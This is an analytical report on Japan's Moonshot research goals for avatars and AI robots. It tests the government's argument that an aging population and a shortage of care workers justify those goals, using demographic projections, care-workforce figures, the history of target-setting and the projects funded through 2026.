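# Aging and labor shortages as the rationale for Japan's Moonshot Goals 1 and 3

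## Japan's aging population, its shortage of care workers and the Moonshot program

Japan's Moonshot Research and Development Program funds high-risk research for up to ten years toward goals that the government sets. Two of the goals, both set for 2050, concern robots. Goal 1 seeks remotely operated stand-ins for people, which officials call cybernetic avatars, and Goal 3 seeks robots that learn and act on their own. The government justifies both goals by citing the country's low birthrate, aging population and shrinking workforce. People most often associate this argument with care for older people, and there are plentiful official statistics on the care workforce.

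### A smaller and older population

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 122,972,528 people in Japan in its census of October 1, 2025. That was 3.17 million (2.5%) fewer than in 2020, and 29.4% of residents were 65 or older, according to Japan Today's *Japan elderly population hits fresh high at 29.4%*, a Kyodo report on the final results. The number of Japanese citizens fell by 4.27 million, but the number of foreign residents rose by 1.09 million to a record 3.84 million, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026).

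The Statistics Bureau's monthly *人口推計* (2026) puts Japan's population at 122.68 million on August 1, 2026, and its working-age population (ages 15 to 64) at 73.29 million on March 1. In September officials put the number of people aged 65 and over at 36.24 million, a record 29.6% of the population, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's elderly population makes up record 29%, highest among other nations* (2026). The Statistics Bureau's figures show that this group has almost stopped growing, with a gain of 15,000 people in the year to March 2026. However, the number aged 75 and over rose by 479,000, and the need for care rises steeply at those ages.

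The National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, a government institute, published the newest national projection in 2023. The table below draws on figures from the Cabinet Office's *高齢化の現状と将来像* (2026), the opening part of its annual white paper on aging. Those figures use the institute's medium assumptions about births and deaths.

| | 2025 (estimate) | 2040 (projection) | 2050 (projection) |
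|---|---|---|---|
| Total population, millions | 123.2 | 112.8 | 104.7 |
| Aged 15 to 64, millions | 73.5 | 62.1 | 55.4 |
| Aged 65 and over, millions | 36.2 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Share aged 65 and over | 29.4% | 34.8% | 37.1% |
| Aged 85 and over, millions | 6.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| People aged 15 to 64 for each person aged 65 and over | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The total for 2025 is slightly higher than the census result because the Cabinet Office used an estimate projected from the 2020 census. Between 2025 and 2050, the working-age population falls by about 18 million, or a quarter, while the number of people over 65 rises by less than 3 million, so most of the coming change is a loss of younger people. The number of people over 85 grows early in this period, with about 3 million more by 2040.

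Births have already dropped below the projection. The institute's medium variant projected 749,000 births to Japanese nationals in 2025, but municipalities registered 670,467, according to the internal affairs ministry's summary of the resident registers, *住民基本台帳に基づく人口、人口動態及び世帯数のポイント* (2026). Children born in 2025 will not reach working age until 2040, so one year below the projection has little effect on the figure for 2050, but several in a row would have a larger one. Migration has the opposite effect, and the same registers show a net gain of about 340,000 foreign residents through migration in 2025.

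Japan's workforce also includes people older than working age. About 9.43 million people aged 65 and over had jobs, according to ministry figures from September 2026 cited in ifeng's report on Japan's centenarians, *日本百岁老人突破10万，长寿社会的另一面* (2026). They made up 13.8% of all workers, and their number had risen for 22 years in a row. If it keeps rising, a forecast that counts only people under 65 will overstate the loss of workers.

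The decline is much steeper in some places than in others. Tokyo was the only one of the 47 prefectures to gain people between 2020 and 2025. In Akita, in the northeast, 40.0% of residents are 65 or older, compared with 22.8% in Tokyo. The number of Japanese citizens in Akita fell by 1.95% in 2025 alone, compared with 0.76% in the country as a whole, as Nippon.com's *Number of Japanese Citizens Drops Below 120 Million* (2026) reports.

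Rural areas will not necessarily need ever more care workers, because the number of older people is also falling in depopulated districts. The Longevity Society Development Center's *訪問介護サービスの需給状況に関する調査* (2025), a survey of home-visit carers, assumes that demand for care will rise in cities and fall in these districts, while the working-age population shrinks almost everywhere. The difficulty in rural areas is more in keeping any service running at all, with few workers and long distances between clients.

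### Long-term care and the people who provide it

Japan pays for most care of older people through long-term care insurance, a compulsory public scheme that municipalities have run since 2000. Residents start paying premiums at 40. A person who needs help applies to the municipality, which sends an assessor, and a local panel then assigns a care level. The levels run from 1, for people who need some help with daily life, to 5, for people who depend on others for almost everything. Two "support" levels below these are for people who need less help. The level determines how much service the insurance will cover each month, and the user pays 10% to 30% of the price. The government sets the prices, so a provider cannot raise them to pay for higher wages.

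The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare estimates that Japan will need about 2.72 million care workers by 2040. 鞠川 (2026), a specialist in the Japanese care industry, writes in the column *日本养老照护体系的结构性断裂正在显形* that this is 570,000 to 690,000 more than the present workforce. The lower figure is better supported. Japan had about 2.126 million care workers in fiscal 2023 (the year to March 2024), 29,000 fewer than a year before, according to ARC WATCHING's *介護事業での人材確保実行策の検討状況* (2025), from the research center of the company Asahi Kasei. The gap is therefore about 570,000 when measured from the fiscal 2022 workforce and about 590,000 from that of fiscal 2023. A gap of 690,000 would mean a workforce of only 2.03 million, well below the count for either year.

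The drop in care workers in fiscal 2023 is perhaps a clearer sign of the shortage than the distant target, since the number of people with certified care needs was still growing. The ministry had calculated that Japan would need about 2.4 million care workers as early as fiscal 2026. Reaching that number would have required adding more than 270,000 workers to the 2023 level in three years.

In a fiscal 2025 survey by the Care Work Foundation, which studies working conditions in the care sector, 65.8% of providers said they were short of staff. For home-visit workers, who help people wash, dress and eat in their own homes, the figure was 82.9%, as ifeng reports. These percentages are based on managers' own judgment and do not show how many workers each provider lacks. *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) presents a survey of special nursing homes, which take the most dependent residents,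 by the Welfare and Medical Service Agency, a public lender to care homes. In late 2025, 64.0% of the homes were short of staff, down five percentage points from a year earlier, but the average shortfall among those homes had grown by 1.9 people to 5.5. The survey also found that 65.1% of homes employed foreign workers. Only 845 of the 3,342 welfare corporations the agency approached replied, so these results are only indicative.

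The shortage already reduces the care people receive. The health ministry's study of its 2024 price revision found that home visits and the number of people receiving them had fallen in cities as well as in mountain districts and on islands. ARC WATCHING attributes the decline mainly to a lack of staff. Financial pressure on providers also contributes. The 2024 revision cut the basic fee for home visits while wages and other costs were rising, and in a survey published by two associations of home-care providers in September 2026, nearly 60% of members had run a deficit the year before.

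Population decline may not fully explain the shortage of care workers. 鞠川 argues that Japan is running out of workers in every industry, so no pay rise could end the shortage in care. Yet care workers earned an average of 303,000 yen a month, including bonuses, in the fiscal 2024 survey, 83,000 yen below the average for all industries, and ARC WATCHING notes that the difference had widened. Members of the health ministry's advisory council pressed for pay to move toward the general average, according to the ministry's *介護人材確保に向けた処遇改善等の課題* (2025). A sector can still attract workers in a shrinking labor market by paying more, although it then takes them from elsewhere. Demographics therefore explain the shortage better in the economy as a whole than in care, where low pay is also a cause and one that the government could at least partly remove.

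Families fill some of the gap, but other employers lose workers as a result. About 106,000 people, roughly 80,000 of them women, left a job to look after a relative in the year before the internal affairs ministry's 2022 employment survey. Many family carers are old themselves. When the main carer is a relative in the same household, both people are 65 or older in 61.9% of cases, according to the health ministry's household survey for 2025, as cited by ifeng.

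### How the Moonshot program works

The program began with *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018), a paper by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the Cabinet Office body that steers national research policy. The council named an aging and declining population first among the country's problems, ahead of natural disasters and climate change. It also pointed out that the European Union, the United States and China were investing far more than Japan in research of this kind, so it was worried about competitors as well as population from the beginning. According to the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goals for the Moonshot Research and Development Program*, the government put 100 billion yen into a fund from its supplementary budget for fiscal 2018 and added 15 billion the next year.

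CSTI adopted the first six goals, including Goals 1 and 3, on January 23, 2020. After CSTI sets a goal, the relevant ministries write a research concept that defines the fields to support, and a funding agency carries it out. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) is the funding agency for Goals 1 and 3. A Strategy Council of officials, researchers and people from industry receives yearly reports and advises on how to divide the money.

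JST appoints one program director for each goal. In 2020 the directors were Norihiro Hagita for Goal 1 and Toshio Fukuda for Goal 3. The director manages the goal's projects as a portfolio and does no research under the goal. The portfolio may include both projects with a small chance of a large result and safer, more modest ones, and a doubtful idea can start as a small feasibility study. The director then moves money toward projects that make progress and proposes to stop those that do not.

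Project managers lead the projects. JST picks them by open call, in consultation with the director. They may be of any nationality but normally work from Japan. A manager draws up the plan, brings in universities and companies, divides the budget among them and can change the project's direction. Managers also look for private sponsors once the work is far enough along.

Under the guidelines for Goal 7, the program's health goal, outside experts evaluate the research in its third and fifth years and, if it continues, in its eighth and tenth. The funding agency evaluates itself in the years between. The fifth-year evaluation matters most, because the body that set the goal then decides whether to continue the research. For Goals 1 and 3, which started in fiscal 2020, that body is CSTI. Its review led in November 2025 to a new focus for Goal 3 on general-purpose humanoid robots.

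The Cabinet Office uses the term "cybernetic avatar" for robots and on-screen figures that act for a person at a distance, and for devices that extend a person's own physical, mental or sensory abilities. Under Goal 1, one operator should be able to run more than ten avatars on a single task by 2030, as quickly and accurately as a single avatar. By 2050, many operators should be able to work together to direct large numbers of avatars in complex tasks.

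In Goal 3, an AI robot is one that learns from its surroundings and acts on its own, unlike an ordinary industrial robot, which repeats programmed motions. The original targets included robots that more than 90% of people would feel comfortable with by 2030, and robots with physical abilities at least equal to those of humans by 2050. Other targets covered automated scientific discovery and work in places dangerous for people.

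Avatars and AI robots would relieve a labor shortage in different ways. An avatar still needs a person to operate it, so avatars help only if they let more people take jobs, such as older people who cannot travel or relatives who cannot leave the house. This is the participation argument. AI robots would do the work themselves where employers cannot find workers, which is the substitution argument. Neither goal's original targets mentioned nursing care or included a number of workers to add or replace. Goal 7, however, had a 2030 target for technology that could provide good medical and nursing care "even with less providers".

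### Care robots before the program

The Japanese government was funding care robots well before 2018. *Major Robot Projects in Japan* (2024), from the Japan Robot Association (JARA), lists a Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry project that ran from fiscal 2013 to 2017 to develop robotic nursing-care devices and bring them into use. A second project, from 2018 to 2022, added work on standards. The Cabinet Office ran its own project from 2014 to 2018, with the stated aim of a "ZERO Intensive Nursing-care Society", as part of ImPACT, the five-year research program that the Moonshot program replaced. CSTI credited ImPACT with some significant results in a short time but complained that parts of it were not daring or original enough, and it wanted the successor to take larger risks.

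## 2018 to 2020: how population decline became the case for the two goals

Kazuhito Hashimoto, a CSTI member and president of the National Institute for Materials Science, proposed the Moonshot program in June 2018 and cited the United States, the European Union, China and Dubai. On December 20, CSTI agreed to launch it, and the cabinet approved its first budget the next day, according to *予算 1000億円投入 ムーンショット型研究開発制度発足* (2019).

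The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation mentioned the low birthrate and aging population in the first sentence of the founding paper but did not return to them. It gave no population figures and did not mention a labor shortage or robots. Most of the paper concerns how to manage risky research and keep up with foreign rivals. So in 2018 population decline was a reason to have an ambitious research program of some kind, and it was not linked to robots until 2019.

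### The visionary council

The government asked a seven-member Visionary Council to draft the goals. Yoshimitsu Kobayashi of Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings chaired it, and the members included two artists, a science-fiction writer and Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. They considered about 1,800 suggestions from the public, along with others from industry and the ministries. On July 31, 2019, the council proposed three areas, 13 visions of the future and 25 example goals in its *Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2019).

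The 25 example goals covered three areas, which were aging, the environment and the frontiers of science. The eight under aging included "cyborg technology" by 2050 and full automation of farming, forestry, fishing and construction by 2040. Another was for avatars, under the name "holographic immortality". By December the council had reworded this goal as avatars through which people could do most of their daily activities.

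Officials told the July meeting that the difficulties of an aging society were a once-in-a-thousand-years chance for innovation, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Kitano said that members had nicknamed the area 開き直る日本, roughly "Japan turns defiant". Kitano thought Japan's greatest opportunity lay where the country seemed to have no way out, because other countries would soon face the same problem.

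Kitano (2019), in *Areas and Visions for Setting Moonshot Goals*, linked particular technologies to three problems of aging: a labor shortage, growing medical needs and falling domestic consumption. Kitano proposed using avatars and cyborg technology to let anyone take part in society, and robots to automate industries such as farming and construction. Kitano also proposed raising the birthrate in the long term. For this, the council had suggested technology to move the whole reproductive process outside the body by 2050, but none of the goals adopted in 2020 included it. Avatars can also support consumption because older people can spend what they earn through them, whereas robots on building sites increase output without adding consumers.

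In July, the science-fiction writer Taiyo Fujii raised the opposite worry, asking how people would earn wages if machines did the work. Fujii suggested research on a basic income, but no other member took up the point at that meeting. Both worries can be justified at once, since employers may lack carers and builders while other people lose their jobs. The case for automation as a remedy for labor shortages therefore depends on robots doing jobs that employers cannot fill.

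Kitano also predicted that many projects would get stuck at 50% to 80% completion, and that the missing breakthroughs would mostly come from unrelated research. Kitano thought even partial success would change society a great deal. Partial success is less certain to do so where the aim is to save labor. If a robot can handle 80% of a night shift in a care home, someone still has to be on duty for the rest.

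### The population figures

Working groups then turned the examples into draft goals and presented them at a symposium in Tokyo on December 17 and 18, 2019. *Expanding human potential toward a society in which everyone can pursue their dreams* (Moonshot International Symposium, 2019) contains Working Group 1's draft of what became Goal 1. *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (Moonshot International Symposium, 2019) contains Working Group 3's draft of Goal 3.

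Both groups used the same official projection for 2050, which put the population at 101.92 million, with 38.41 million people (37.7%) aged 65 or older. The working-age population would fall to 52.75 million, from 75.06 million at the time. In the English reports, Working Group 1 misprinted the total population as "10.192 million", and Working Group 3 mistakenly gave 37.7% as the current share of older people. The newest projection shows a slightly smaller decline, with almost 3 million more people in 2050 and over 2.5 million more of working age.

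Neither group worked out how much technology would have to contribute, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If Japan is to produce as much in 2050 as in 2019, output per working-age person must rise by about 42% (75.06 ÷ 52.75 = 1.42) in 31 years, or 1.1% a year.

This is a strict test, because the population sharing the output will also shrink. On the newest projection, output per working-age person would have to rise by only about 13% between 2025 and 2050, or 0.5% a year, to keep output per resident steady. Work by people over 65 would lower the requirement further. Robots could supply some of the increase, but so could software, better management or ordinary machinery, so the national figures alone do not establish a need for humanlike robots or avatars.

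Care is a harder case because the need for it grows as the workforce shrinks. If the same share of working-age people worked in care in 2050 as in 2025, there would be about 85% more people over 85 for each care worker. Productivity growth in the rest of the economy would help only if it freed people to move into care or paid for higher wages there.

### The participation argument

Working Group 1 treated the labor shortage mainly as a problem of people who could work but were shut out of the workforce. Someone who had to stay home to care for a relative could send an avatar to work, and an experienced craftsman who had grown physically weak could keep doing skilled jobs. There was a small precedent in a Japanese robot café, where people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, had served customers through remote-controlled robots.

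The group called its economic plan "Avatar Capitalism". Avatars would be a new form of capital that individuals or companies could own or share, and people could use them to sell their abilities anywhere in the world. The group wanted to reduce inequality, in response to the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that capitalism tends to widen it. But it left the theory for later research and did not settle who would own the avatars. Ownership matters a great deal for inequality, because a company that owned the avatars could keep much of the income from them.

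The group also did not estimate how many people avatars would bring into work. About 106,000 people left jobs in a year to care for relatives, while the projection implies an average loss of about 720,000 working-age people a year between 2019 and 2050. If avatars had kept all of those carers in work, they would have offset about 15% of one year's loss. The real figure would be lower, since many jobs do not suit an avatar and many carers have no hours to spare. Older people are a larger group, but many already work without avatars.

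Working Group 1 also warned of serious labor shortages, and it listed a remedy among the "ripple effects" of its 2030 milestone. Operators in different time zones could keep avatars working around the clock and relieve people who now work at night. In practice, Japanese employers would hire people abroad without bringing them to Japan. People in Japan could just as easily work for employers abroad. In one of the group's examples, a person works for half an hour in a Brazilian factory and an hour in a New York shop before a morning meeting in Tokyo. Such work might be good for the operator, but it would not ease labor shortages in places like Akita's care homes.

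When each avatar has its own operator, an hour of work in a shop still takes an hour of somebody's time. The operator can work from elsewhere, which may save travel time, but the country gains a worker only if the operator would not otherwise have had a job.

An operator who runs ten avatars at once has an average of six minutes an hour for each. The 2030 target is for more than ten, so each avatar must need less than a tenth of the operator's time and work on its own the rest of the time. The working group's milestone for 2040 was more than 100 avatars per person, which leaves under 36 seconds an hour for each.

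Even these limits are generous, because avatars will sometimes need help at the same moment. If each of ten avatars needs the operator 5% of the time, at random, then whenever one needs help, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. One of them then has to wait, but the target requires ten avatars to work as quickly and accurately as one. Robots that greet visitors or patrol a building might meet this target. It is much harder to meet when bathing or lifting a frail person, which needs constant attention. Goal 1 can therefore save labor only if its avatars become largely autonomous, and autonomy is the subject of Goal 3.

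The education and science ministry (MEXT) wrote the research concepts for Goals 1 and 3 in February 2020. The concept for Goal 1, *R&D Concept of “Realization of a society …”* (2020), bases its demographic case only on enabling older people and those who care for relatives or children to play an active part in society. It leaves out the working group's population figures and claim about the labor shortage.

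### The substitution argument

Working Group 3 argued more directly that, as the workforce declined, AI robots could take over dangerous work and fill jobs for which employers could not find people. But only two of the four visionary council examples it began from, the automation of farming and of construction, came from the area on aging. The other two, AI capable of Nobel Prize-level science and robots in space, came from the area on frontiers. Goal 3 therefore also covers laboratory research and work on the moon, which an aging population does little to justify.

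For Goal 3, MEXT's *R&D concept of “Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn …”* (2020) again begins with the low birthrate and aging population, then calls for robots in "dangerous or understaffed sites". The ministry expected labor shortages in construction, farming, forestry and fishing. It did not name care, although care providers were among the employers struggling most to find staff. Toshio Fukuda, the program director, added that by 2030 robots might, for example, serve customers in a specially prepared shop, or do building, farm or logging work on level ground in calm weather.

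Working Group 3 had drawn up a timetable for care. By 2030, robots would support people at care level 2. By 2040, they would look after people at level 5 in care homes and hospitals for 24 hours without staff present. By 2050, they would provide level 5 care in people's own homes. The order makes sense because a care home is a more controlled setting than a private house.

These stages would have tested the substitution argument fairly well. If robots run a ward overnight without staff, anyone can count the shifts saved. "Support" at level 2 is vaguer, since a robot might help a little and save no staff time. But the stages did not become targets, and the group listed all three only as ripple effects of robots for places where people find it hard to work, alongside clearing rubble and building a moon base.

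### The targets adopted in January 2020

CSTI considered six draft goals on January 23, 2020. The Cabinet Office's summary for the meeting listed the problems in the area of aging as the low birthrate, the shrinking workforce, hundred-year lives and the "society in which all 100 million people play an active part", a government slogan of the time. This list was compatible with both participation and substitution. The council adopted the goals that day, and the government planned to spend the program's money over five years, according to Jiji Press' *政府、2050年までにAIロボ開発 「ムーンショット目標」を選定* (2020).

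The table summarizes the targets for Goals 1 and 3 from the Cabinet Office's English text.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1: avatar infrastructure | One person runs more than 10 avatars on one task, as quickly and accurately as one avatar | Several people run large numbers of avatars and robots in large, complex tasks | Avatars per operator in 2030; no number for 2050 |
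| Goal 1: avatar life | Anyone willing can extend their physical, mental and sensory abilities for specific tasks | Anyone willing can extend them to the top level | Human abilities, and whether society welcomes the new lifestyle |
| Goal 3: robots among people | Robots behave well under certain conditions, and over 90% of people feel comfortable with them | Robots have physical abilities at least equal to those of humans and grow in harmony with human life | Comfort in 2030; physical ability in 2050 |
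| Goal 3: science | Robots support discovery on specific problems | Robots aim to discover important principles and solutions | Scientific discoveries |
| Goal 3: difficult places | Robots work unattended under human supervision in specific circumstances | Robots judge and act for themselves where people find it hard to work | Degree of autonomy |

No target covers hours of care, unfilled vacancies or people entering work. The closest to a labor-saving target is the ratio of ten avatars to one operator, which has no counterpart for 2050. A hundred people running a hundred avatars could meet the 2050 wording without saving any labor. The 2030 target for robots in difficult places also does not limit the number of supervisors. If every robot needs its own supervisor, the robots keep workers out of danger without reducing the number of workers the employer needs.

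The 90% target, which CSTI replaced along with Goal 3's other 2030 targets in November 2025, concerned people's feelings about robots. Comfort matters in care because a robot cannot help residents who refuse to have it near them, but people may also feel comfortable with a robot that does nothing useful. The target did not specify who should be asked, or whether they should have lived or worked with the robot first.

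The visionary council's two automation goals would have addressed the labor shortage much more directly. They called for full automation of farming and construction by 2040, which anyone could have checked against the number of people still working in those industries. Working Group 3 started from these goals but replaced them with robots for places where people find it hard to work, and moved the date to 2050. Goal 5, the program's food goal, did not include the automation of farming either. The original goals were perhaps unrealistic, but without them Goal 3 was still justified by a labor shortage that none of its targets measured.

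Similarly, the targets leave out rural decline. Working Group 1 warned that rural communities could collapse and gave the hollowing out of local towns as a reason to act. It suggested that people might farm and fish by remote control by 2050. This could help a village by keeping its fields in use, and villagers could also take city jobs through avatars without moving away. But if people in Tokyo operate the farm machines, the wages go to Tokyo too. No target for either goal mentions regions, so a project could meet all of them without helping any rural town.

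Planners did write the care shortage into Goal 7, the health goal, in July 2020. In the research plan for that goal, the Cabinet Office and three ministries predicted a shortfall of 680,000 care workers and warned that hospitals and care providers would leave rural areas while demand in the cities grew explosively. AMED, the agency that runs Goal 7, projected on a slide in *Moonshot goal of health & medical field* that one in five people would be in medical and nursing work by 2035, though the research plan gives the date as 2040.

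The division between ministries probably explains much of the difference. Officials told the visionary council in July 2019 that JST could not fully handle medical goals and that the government's health policy headquarters would have to be involved. The headquarters then assigned research meant for use in medicine and care to Goal 7, in cooperation with Goals 1 to 3. This left Goals 1 and 3 justified by aging but not required to show results in care. Even Goal 7, which aims for good care with fewer providers, does not specify how many fewer.

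## 2020 to 2026: what the projects produced and how the targets changed

### Avatar trials

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, leads a Goal 1 project to let one person control several avatars at once. The project is meant especially for people who cannot easily travel to a workplace, such as homemakers and older people, according to its report for fiscal 2024. The program director, Norihiro Hagita, reported in *目標1「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」* (2025) that the team had run 74 trials in customer service, medicine, education and other fields by September 2024. Avatars guided travelers at Kobe Airport, for example, and operators in Japan and abroad used them to promote sales in Dubai.

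The largest trial, Avatar Land, ran for 20 days in Osaka in September 2024. It tested a network built to run 1,000 avatars. According to the Cabinet Office's text of the Goal 1 evaluation, CSTI later credited the network with connecting more than 100 avatars on different tasks at once, but 1,000 only in simulation. These figures measure the network's capacity and do not show how many operators the avatars needed.

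CSTI also recorded a trial in which one person ran 20 avatars, though only on a simple task. That is double the number in the 2030 target, but the target also required the operator to match the speed and accuracy of a single avatar, and CSTI gave no figures for either.

Kouta Minamizawa's project at Keio University built a system with which one person with severe disabilities can run five avatars, half the target number, or two people can share one. Operators used it in real jobs, working remotely for more than a month. Hagita reported that 150 people worked as operators in the first three years at a Tokyo café where disabled people serve customers through robots. The café is good evidence for the participation argument, since these operators have great difficulty finding other work, but their number is tiny compared with the expected loss of working-age people. When two people share an avatar,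 they also use more labor than an ordinary job would, although it may be well worth it for them.

Avatars also guided visitors around a pavilion on all 184 days of Expo 2025 in Osaka, according to ATR, the research institute that ran the trial. This shows that the machines can work for months in a crowded public place, but not whether the pavilion needed fewer staff.

### Goal 1's new targets

Outside reviewers for JST judged Goal 1's results far above expectations and found that it had met all its 2025 milestones, according to Hagita's 2026 report under the same title. But they also asked the program to explain more clearly to the public how avatars would make society more productive. The project teams had run about 100 trials in public places by then, but trials of this kind mostly show that an avatar can do a job. Measuring productivity also requires counting the hours of work that went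 in.

In April 2025 Hagita proposed keeping both of Goal 1's 2030 targets and extending the first. CSTI instead replaced them on November 28, 2025, when it decided to continue the goal for another five years. The new first target is for several people to operate ten or more avatars or robots on several tasks by 2030. The 2050 targets did not change.

A Cabinet Office summary describes this as an upward revision, and coordinating several operators and tasks is harder in some ways than having one person repeat a single task. But the new target, like the 2050 one, does not limit the number of operators, so it no longer requires saving labor.

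Three narrower targets replaced the second one. Researchers are to demonstrate avatar-based remote work that could attract private investors. They are also to show that brain-machine interfaces, which read brain signals to control a device, can help disabled people communicate. The third target is for treatments that use tiny devices or modified cells inside the body. The program counts these devices and cells as avatars too.

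One of the two services Hagita plans to start by 2030 would let people work through avatars, first in manufacturing, with Murata Machinery and Mitsubishi Motors among the possible partners. Hagita points out that workers in semiconductor and food factories can spend more than 30 minutes getting in and out. An avatar that stays inside would save that time, which is about 6% of an eight-hour shift. The gain would disappear if the avatar worked 10% more slowly than a person.

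The other service has the slogan "End of Kaigo", or the end of nursing care. A bedridden person would use brain signals to adjust the bed, fetch things and operate a robot that helps with using the toilet. This could directly reduce the need for carers, because people who need care would operate the equipment themselves. The service would not suit many people with advanced dementia, and the technology is at an early stage. One team had tested an electrode that surgeons can insert through a blood vessel, without opening the skull, but only in pigs. It still gave a good signal after 49 days.

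Hagita will judge the program partly by its number of avatar users, counting people of working age, older people and users abroad. This count will not separate new workers from people who already had jobs. A think tank estimated that avatars could add 68 trillion yen to the economy in 2050, but this is also weak evidence because the estimate assumes wide adoption and includes 19 trillion yen from devices and cells inside the body.

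The official case for Goal 1 has come to emphasize labor shortages, which MEXT's 2020 research concept left out. In a November 2023 report to the Strategy Council, the director promised to solve them through higher productivity. JST's *Moonshot Goal 1* page now begins with a falling birthrate and an aging population that are "raising concerns about labor shortages". It then repeats the argument about participation, with carers, parents and older people as the main examples. In 2026 Hagita added that avatars would help relieve shortages across 16 industries, and that Goal 3's AI robots would help further.

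### Goal 3's first prototypes

CSTI judged Goal 3's progress steady. Researchers had built a humanoid for housework and nursing support, and a robot that estimates changes in the condition of a person receiving care and adjusts its help. Both were prototypes demonstrated under specific conditions, according to the Cabinet Office's text of the Goal 3 evaluation. Other teams had used AI robots to find substances that help plants withstand harsh conditions, and had tested robots that install solar panels on a simulated lunar surface.

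JST's outside reviewers were less satisfied. They concluded that it was partly unclear whether the program would meet its milestones, or that it had not produced the expected results. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who became program director in December 2025, published their findings in *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* (2026).

Five of the eight projects received the top grade, including the one that built the humanoid for nursing support. The reviewers' main complaint was that the teams had worked separately and not combined their results. They also criticized some projects for focusing on near-term products when they should have done more fundamental research for 2050.

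### The change to humanoids

On November 28, 2025, CSTI continued Goal 3 but replaced all three of its 2030 targets, including the 90% comfort target, with two new ones. The first is to build, by 2030, a prototype of a general-purpose autonomous humanoid that can complete a series of tasks at a particular site, with human help, while adapting to changes around it. The prototype must be good enough to attract private investment. The second is to lay the technical foundations for a humanoid that can cope with any situation. CSTI kept the 2050 targets, including those for scientific discovery and work in difficult places.

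A footnote to the first target lists care facilities as possible sites, along with hospitals, factories, homes, laboratories and disaster areas. This is the first mention of care in the targets for either goal, but it does not commit anyone to work on care, because a humanoid that works only in a factory would also meet the target.

CSTI justified the change by saying that AI robots could relieve labor shortages and provide daily support and care for an aging population, and would also create a huge market. American and Chinese developers were connecting generative AI to humanoids and had begun trials in factories and warehouses. CSTI argued that Japan had an advantage in robotics and should take the lead. Aging was already a reason to want useful robots of some kind in 2020, so foreign competition, which was new in 2025, better explains why CSTI changed the targets when it did.

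Japan's advantage is also debatable. In its September 2025 draft of the revised research concept, the education ministry ranked Japan fourth in recent patent filings that combine AI and robotics, behind China, South Korea and the United States. However, it rated Japan ahead in cognitive developmental robotics, which uses ideas about child learning to build robots that learn.

CSTI argues for a human shape because people design tools, buildings and equipment for their own bodies, so a humanoid could use stairs, doors and switches without rebuilding. The argument is strong for homes and building sites but weaker for care homes, which usually have level floors and lifts for wheelchairs. A robot with arms on a wheeled base could reach most of the places a humanoid could in a care home. *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*, Kuniyoshi's call for proposals, allows other shapes.

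The call uses dressing a person as an example of a series of tasks. The robot would have to fetch clothes from a drawer, unfold and unbutton them, help the person into them and fasten the buttons. It should still succeed if the clothes are in the wrong place or a sleeve is inside out. Care workers deal with such small surprises all day, so dressing would be a good test of whether a robot can adapt. Kuniyoshi did not want proposals for robots that learn one particular action through huge amounts of training.

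The test is less informative about labor. Kuniyoshi plans to show by 2028 that a robot can complete at least one task that earlier robots could not, and by 2030 that the prototype can handle tasks from at least two kinds of site. The 2030 robots may still have human help, and neither the new targets nor Kuniyoshi's benchmarks limit how much. The old target also set no limit on supervisors.

### The projects chosen in 2026

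In May 2026 JST chose 14 projects from 53 applicants. Three "integrated" projects develop both a robot's body and its AI, four "specialized" projects work on parts of the problem, and seven smaller "elemental" projects explore new ideas (JST, 2026). The table shows the seven larger projects, based on the plans in Kuniyoshi's report and the budget limits in the call.

| Project manager | Main settings | Planned result by 2030 | Maximum budget over five years |
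|---|---|---|---|
| Tetsuya Ogata, Waseda University | Nursing care | Robot changes diapers | 3 billion yen |
| Kento Kawaharazuka, University of Tokyo | House moves and housework | Robot adapts quickly to unfamiliar places and objects, and does one-off jobs | 3 billion yen |
| Kensuke Harada, Osaka University | Construction and manufacturing | Robot attaches loads to cranes, and collects and inspects test pieces | 3 billion yen |
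| Sho Sakaino, University of Tsukuba | Food production, logistics and farming | Robot does ten or more kinds of non-routine work | 1 billion yen |
| Takahiro Nozaki, Keio University | Food processing, construction and daily care | Robot completes series of tasks in all three settings | 1 billion yen |
| Mitsuhiro Hayashibe, Tohoku University | Farming | Robot does three or more farm tasks that need two arms | 1 billion yen |
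| Jun Morimoto, Kyoto University | Dismantling objects and skateboarding | Robot builds new skills from its own experience | 1 billion yen |

The elemental projects can each receive up to 100 million yen over three years. Their subjects include electronic skin, hands that remain safe when the software fails, and ways to sense how much force is comfortable for a person receiving help. Altogether, the 14 projects could receive up to 13.7 billion yen for direct costs.

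Three of the 14 project summaries, those for Ogata's, Harada's and Hayashibe's projects, cite labor shortages or a falling number of workers. These three projects account for up to 7 billion yen, about half of the total. The other summaries give mainly technical reasons for the research, although several of those projects would also test robots in industries short of workers.

Ogata's robot, AIREC, continues a project from the program's first five years, in which a team built a robot that could touch people safely and learn varied movements from little data. Ogata chose diaper changing for 2030 because it combines the basic movements of care, such as turning a person over, wiping the skin, and removing and putting on clothing. Care workers also badly want help with it. The task suits the substitution argument because residents need changing at night too, when few staff are on duty. But the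 published milestone does not specify whether a care worker must be present or how long the robot may take. If a worker is in the room, AIREC might reduce back strain more than it saves staff time.

Harada's construction project has a clearer measure for one of its jobs. By 2030, the humanoid is meant to inspect and maintain test pieces by itself every day, so an employer could count the visits that workers no longer have to make. Harada aims for practical use at a limited number of sites by the same year.

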